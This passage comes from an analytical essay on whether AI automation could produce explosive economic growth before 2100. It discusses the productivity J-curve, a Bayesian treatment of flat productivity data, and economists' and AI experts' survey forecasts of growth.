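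Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given. In a real economy, firms would use some of the extra output to build more chips and power plants. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu include this feedback in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They treat AI systems as workers that the economy can manufacture, and ask how cheap these would have to be for output to grow by more than 30% a year with no technical progress at all. The answer depends on the share of output that people save, s:

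cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate that matching a human brain's computing power cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. A saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a rich country, would then be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and even a saving rate of 100% would barely be enough. They expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference would delay the result by about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, and someone would still have to develop the software.

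Erdil and Besiroglu don't think full automation is necessary either. If machines did 90% of tasks practically without limit and every worker moved to the other 10%, then at an elasticity of 0.5 output would be 100 times that of an economy in which people do everything. This is the ceiling in the worked example. They treat it as a large one-off gain that might come quickly, whereas the example spreads most of it over 150 years. A 100-fold increase over 25 years requires growth of 20% a year, but over a century it requires less than 5%.

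They admit several weaknesses in this argument. Machines might not become practically unlimited, since by their estimate all the computers in the world in 2023 could have simulated at most 100 million workers. The share of tasks left to humans is also unknown, and adoption could take a very long time. A government could add bottlenecks by law, such as requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. They doubt such laws would last, citing Britain's bans on the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

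### The productivity J-curve

In the task model, bottlenecks keep growth flat. Measured growth can also fall, a pattern called the productivity J-curve, because firms spend years preparing to use a new technology and statisticians don't count most of that work as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. Ten of them stop making goods and spend a year reorganising the work around a new AI system. Output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the accounts treated the reorganisation as an investment worth $1 million, there would be no drop. The next year all 100 employees return to production, and the new methods let them make goods worth $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28%, though the real improvement over the old methods is 15%.

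Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) developed this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They inferred the size of the hidden investment from the stock market, reasoning that investors value a company's reorganised methods and trained staff even though these don't appear in its accounts. Counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software, they found that American TFP was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

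That correction is large for the level of productivity but modest for its growth rate. It would add about half a percentage point a year to growth if the gap built up over thirty years, or about 0.3 points if it built up over fifty. Either figure could account for much of a typical slowdown, but both are far smaller than the acceleration that should precede a singularity.

Electricity is the classic example of delayed gains. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) asked why American factories took so long to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share didn't reach half until the 1920s.

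The first factories to switch to electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the building still had to fit the shafts. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually meant building a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

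So a technology can be forty years old before most of its benefits arrive. But in that case the delay came mainly from slow adoption, and hidden investment alone can't depress productivity growth for so long. If firms devote a steady 10% of their effort to reorganising, measured output is lower than it should be but grows at the normal rate. To hold growth down by a percentage point, hidden investment has to rise by about one percentage point of output every year. After twenty years it would amount to almost a fifth of output, about as much as all the private investment recorded in the American accounts. The earlier investments should have started to raise output well before then.

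The J-curve is therefore a plausible explanation for several disappointing years after a technology arrives, but a much less plausible one for a slowdown that has lasted, with interruptions, since the early 1970s. It also fits the recent figures poorly, because American productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the decade before, and a dip caused by investment in modern AI should have slowed it. Other causes may be hiding a dip, but that would need separate evidence.

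Even a clear dip would not specifically indicate a singularity. Electricity gave factories one decade of fast productivity growth, followed by growth within the normal range. Any technology that forces firms to reorganise should require the same unmeasured preparation, whether it eventually doubles productivity growth for ten years or does much more.

### Faster coding, few extra releases

Programming is one of the best places to look for delayed gains, because AI is good at it and its intermediate steps leave records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised the number of finished software releases by only 30%.

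A weak link could produce this result. Suppose coding accounts for 36% of the cost of a release, and deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval account for the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between these tasks is 0.5 and only coding becomes 2.8 times as productive, releases rise by 30%. Infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%. For a larger increase, AI would have to speed up the other work too.

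A delay could also explain why releases lag behind coding. Companies may have plenty of unreleased code and need time to change how they review and ship it, much as factory owners needed time to move their machines. Some of the additional code may also be of little use, which would make coding activity a poor measure of progress. If delay is the cause, releases should catch up with coding over a few years even if AI gets no better at anything else. If a weak link is the cause, the gap should persist until AI takes on testing and planning, and then close quickly.

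Effects are even smaller for firms as a whole, and most executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues had seen none. Suppose a task that accounts for 5% of a firm's costs becomes twice as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm's output rises by about 2.6%, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales.

Profits are an even worse guide to AI's effect on productivity. If one bakery gets an oven that bakes twice as fast, its profits rise. If every bakery gets the same oven, competition lowers the price of bread and customers receive most of the benefit. Flat profits among firms that use AI could therefore mean either that AI hasn't made them more productive or that it has made both them and their rivals more productive. Data on output per hour would distinguish the two cases if price and quality were measured well.

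## How far flat data should lower the probability of a singularity before 2100

Flat data should lower the probability of a singularity before 2100 only to the extent that they are less likely if one is coming than if none is. Anyone who uses them as evidence therefore has to estimate how likely they are in each case.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives a 15% probability to a gradual singularity before 2100, in which machines slowly replace people, 15% to a sudden one, which follows a threshold or the end of the last bottleneck, and 70% to none. Data count as flat if productivity growth stays within its range over the past century. If a gradual singularity is coming, the probability of flat data is 40%, because it might already have pushed growth out of that range, but might not have if it is due in the 2090s. The probability is 90% if a sudden singularity is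 coming and 95% if none is, which leaves a 5% chance that an ordinary boom pushes growth out of the range.

Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the data, then divide by the sum of the products, which is 0.86 here:

| | Before the data | Probability of flat data | Product | After flat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual singularity | 15% | 0.4 | 0.060 | 7.0% |
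| Sudden singularity | 15% | 0.9 | 0.135 | 15.7% |
| No singularity | 70% | 0.95 | 0.665 | 77.3% |

Flat data lower the probability of a singularity before 2100 from 30% to about 23%. They halve the chance of a gradual singularity but barely change the chance of a sudden one.

### When the data matter

Different starting assumptions give very different results, even for people who agree that the total chance was 30%:

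| Gradual, before | Sudden, before | Probability of flat data if gradual | Any singularity, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 0.8 | 27.7% |
| 15% | 15% | 0.4 | 22.7% |
| 15% | 15% | 0.1 | 18.4% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.4 | 15.3% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.1 | 4.3% |
| 0% | 30% | – | 28.9% |

A sceptic who thinks any singularity must be gradual and should be visible by now can lower their probability from 30% to about 4%. If the initial 30% is split evenly between gradual and sudden singularities, flat data can't lower the total below about 17%, however strongly they count against a gradual one. So most of the dispute is about the prior probability of a sudden singularity, which we can't determine from flat growth figures.

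The final probability also depends on the starting total. Someone who starts at 60%, split evenly, ends at about 51% after seeing the same data. Flat data would lower the probability from 30% to 10% only if such data were nearly four times as likely without a singularity as with one.

Repeating the calculation for every indicator that fails would be a mistake, because Nordhaus's tests overlap too much to be treated as independent. If his four failed or ambiguous tests were independent, and each had the probabilities in the example, the chance of a gradual singularity would drop from 15% to about 0.6%. Another flat year also adds little evidence to the ten before it.

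### Theories that expect flat data

Flat data don't undermine a theory that predicts them, but they don't support it either. In the example, the probability of a sudden singularity rises slightly, from 15% to 15.7%, only because a gradual one has become less likely. A sudden singularity becomes less likely relative to ordinary growth with no singularity, which goes from 4.7 to 4.9 times as probable.

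Flat data could strongly favour a singularity only if they were unlikely under ordinary growth, but ordinary growth gives them a probability of 0.95. Even a singularity theory that guaranteed flat data would therefore improve its odds against ordinary growth by only about 5%.

Critics who expect flat data therefore need to say what other evidence would prove them wrong, and some can. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, a singularity follows within six years of full automation of software research. If AI systems had done all of that research for fifteen years while economic growth stayed ordinary, that would be strong evidence against the model. Someone who blames bottlenecks for the flat data should expect growth to rise once machines can do every essential task cheaply and firms have had time to build them. Decades of falling growth rates also count against hyperbolic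 growth.

Hanson's theory of growth in steps is harder to test because it predicts steady growth until a jump at an unknown date. Only the passage of time without a jump counts against it. He suggested in 2000 that the next jump could come within about a century, so his theory will look much weaker if none has come by 2100.

A critic who discounts the flat data may also keep moving the threshold for a singularity, saying that AI must first automate research, then robotics, then the supply of electricity. Each could be a real obstacle, and finding one doesn't refute the general idea. But each postponement should push some of the probability past 2100; otherwise the theory makes no testable prediction about this century.

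### Why the date of the observation matters

Flat data in 2015 say little about a singularity in 2090, while flat data in 2085 would say a great deal. Suppose that someone in 2015 gave 15% to a gradual singularity and 15% to a sudden one, each equally likely to arrive in any year from 2016 to 2100. The gradual kind shows in the statistics 30 years ahead, the sudden kind gives no warning, and ordinary growth never produces a false alarm. The table compares what this person should believe at later dates, first knowing only that no singularity has happened yet, and then knowing that the data have been flat too:

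| Year | No singularity so far | No singularity so far, and flat data |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| 2026 | 27.2% | 22.9% |
| 2050 | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| 2085 | 7.0% | 3.6% |

In 2015, flat data lower the probability by about an eighth, because they can't rule out a singularity after 2045. By 2085 they lower it by almost half, because any gradual singularity due before 2100 should already be visible. However, much of the decline down the table comes from having fewer years left before 2100 in which a singularity could happen, not from the productivity data.

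If gradual singularities gave only ten years of warning, flat data in 2026 would lower the probability from 27.2% to just 25.8%.

### Nordhaus or Roodman?

Nordhaus uses several decades of fairly good American data, while Roodman uses rough estimates for the world over about 12,000 years. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant asked the commenter who put the probability of a singularity before 2100 below 50% how Nordhaus's article affected his view of Roodman's projection. The participant guessed that the commenter gave Nordhaus more weight because the article was newer, more detailed and more trustworthy.

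Max Daniel, another participant, thought this would be a bad reason. The journal had only just published the article, but Nordhaus had been circulating a draft since 2015. Daniel, who had only skimmed Roodman's work, also thought each model was more detailed than the other in some respects. Roodman includes random shocks, while Nordhaus makes more assumptions about how labour and capital combine to produce output. The commenter agreed, and added that Nordhaus uses a small amount of short-term data and makes much stronger assumptions about technological change.

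Daniel's objection is fair, but the recent and long-run growth records still aren't equally useful for every question. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), would rely more on the recent record for the near future, because those data are better, and increasingly on the long record for later decades. In the long record, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Davidson concludes that 120 years of steady growth in the richest economies can't rule out another increase, though he wouldn't confidently expect one from these figures alone.

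The commenter's delay of 20 to 40 years for persistent stagnation would move Roodman's median from 2047 to between 2067 and 2087, which is still before 2100, so that delay alone wouldn't bring the probability below 50% for someone who trusted Roodman's model. A probability below 50% would require a longer delay or doubts about the model itself, such as the commenter's doubts about population growth. He also thought that a singularity would be among the most important facts about the future even if it were 100 years away.

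### Published forecasts

Few forecasters have published a probability of explosive growth, and economists more often publish an expected growth rate. These figures answer different questions:

| Forecast | Date | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 2021 | AI makes world output grow by more than 30% a year before 2100 | At least 10% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | Widespread automation and explosive growth (over 30% a year) by 2100 | About 50% |
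| Economists in a 2025–26 survey | 2026 | Average US growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% a year |
| AI experts in the same survey | 2026 | Average US growth, 2045–2049 | 3.0% a year |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Addition to US TFP growth from AI in the near term | 0.07 points a year |

Davidson thought there was a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Multiplying the two minimums gives his figure of 10%. In the same report, he gave at least a 25% chance that growth would instead slow to about 1.4% a year by 2100, with the world economy doubling only every 50 years or so.

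Davidson's 2021 estimate predates ChatGPT, and someone who now considers human-level AI much more likely would raise it. But if the chance of explosive growth given human-level AI stays at a third, the total would rise only to a third even if human-level AI were certain. Davidson's later work on software explosions assumes full automation, so it doesn't replace the 2021 figure.

He also looked for a survey of experts on growth up to 2100. In the best one he found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth of income per person would stay below 5% a year. The average could stay below 5% even if growth became explosive near the end of the century. Growth of 2% a year from 2025 to 2087, followed by 20% a year until 2100, averages 4.9%. The experts probably didn't have such a path in mind. The survey gave them data only from the twentieth century and included no question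 about explosive growth.

### Forecasting AI and forecasting growth

People can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about what it will do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated the two questions in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants judged how likely each of three levels of AI progress was by 2030, then forecast economic growth with and without assuming rapid progress.

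In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at least as cheaply and reliably. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
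| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The median economist thinks rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth in the late 2040s. That is enough to make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050, but growth of 3.5% is well within the historical range. These economists would expect fairly flat data even after AI had overtaken people at most tasks. Their most common reason was the slow and uneven spread of new technology. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

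Median forecasts don't show the probability of extreme growth, which matters most here. A forecaster with a median of 2.5% could still see a 10% chance of explosive growth. But the economists' combined forecasts for 2045–2049 imply only a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year, even if AI progress is rapid, and so a lower chance of growth reaching 20%. AI experts were more open to high growth, and some forecast rates well above 10%.

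Part of the gap between Davidson's one-third and the survey's forecasts arises because they answer different questions. His estimate runs to 2100, while the survey stops at 2050. The survey's rapid scenario also assumes that machines surpass people at most tasks, whereas Davidson considered AI that could replace human labour very effectively throughout production and research. If the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, an economist could consistently forecast 3.5% growth in the survey and expect explosive growth once machines could do every task.

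The sample has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and received 147 completed surveys, or about 3%, before excluding some respondents who didn't meet their criteria. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and location, but these weights can't correct for differences in interest in the subject. The survey took eight hours on average, and people willing to spend that long on it may have unusual views about AI.

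Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters largely share the same economics and disagree about whether such AI will arrive. If the survey is right, better AI systems won't settle the disagreement, and many economists will want to see the growth itself.

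A prediction about AI capability can therefore be correct even if a growth explosion never comes. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median forecast was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. Roodman's median year for the explosion is also 2047, but the researchers did not predict how fast firms would use such machines or how much output would grow.

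Daron Acemoglu's low estimate is about AI that firms can use soon. He argues that most of the tasks AI can currently affect are low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. He therefore estimates that AI will add only 0.07 points a year to productivity growth, which would raise productivity by about 0.7% after ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel make different assumptions about adoption and how many tasks firms can profitably automate, and estimate a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Economists at the OECD estimate 0.25 to 0.6 points.

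Acemoglu's critics have a good case that his figure is too low for AI systems that keep improving, since his calculation covers only realistic near-term uses. However, this dispute hardly bears on the singularity, because Nordhaus could still be right even if Acemoglu's figure were almost twenty times too low. An extra 1.3 points a year would leave American growth far below 20%, and Aghion and Bunel expect the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

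### How much warning would the data give?

The kind of singularity determines whether the warning signals that Nordhaus expected would come in time for governments to respond. On the hyperbola that explodes in 2100, growth takes 27 years to rise from 5% to 20%. In the simulation with fully automated software research, the whole process takes less than six years. A government that needed three years of data to recognise a new trend and four more to pass laws would be too late in the simulated case.

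A signal can also be false. The opening example assumed that ordinary growth had only a 5% chance of leaving its historical range, so growth outside that range would raise the probability of a singularity to 75%. If ordinary booms are common and that chance is 20%, the probability after the same signal is only 43%. In the late 1990s, information technology arguably added 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth, and no singularity followed. A test sensitive enough to give decades of notice would probably have given a false signal then.

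Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, might give a clearer signal than growth. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid AI scenario, and to 59.2% in the slow one. That gap of about four points is large for a series that usually moves slowly, but it would take most of 25 years to appear, and ageing also lowers participation.

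If Nordhaus is wrong that a singularity would come with warning, governments can't safely wait for signs of it before preparing. Suppose that preparing costs 1 unit and being unprepared costs 50. A government can put off preparing for a gradual singularity until the signs appear, so the risk of waiting comes from a sudden one. In the opening example, a sudden singularity had a 15% probability, which makes the expected cost of waiting 7.5 units. Flat data raise that probability to 15.7% and the expected cost to 7.9 units. The data lower the overall probability of a singularity but don't weaken the case for preparing early. For a sceptic who gives a sudden singularity a 1% chance, the expected cost of waiting is about half a unit, less than the cost of preparing, so the sceptic should wait.

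This assumes that governments know what to prepare, which is far from clear. Of the economists surveyed, 72% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if AI displaces people gradually and other work remains, but workers would have little to retrain for if machines took over most work within a few years.

Some policies would work whether or not a warning came. If workers receive 53% of income, a government that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15% collects about 23% of all income. If labour's share fell to 20%, it would collect only 18%, just when more people might need support. A single rate of 23% on both would raise 23% in either case. Karger and colleagues cite a proposal of this kind by Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, who argue that current tax systems encourage too much automation. But capital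 can move abroad more easily than workers can, so a country that raised its tax on capital alone might lose some of the investment it hoped to tax.
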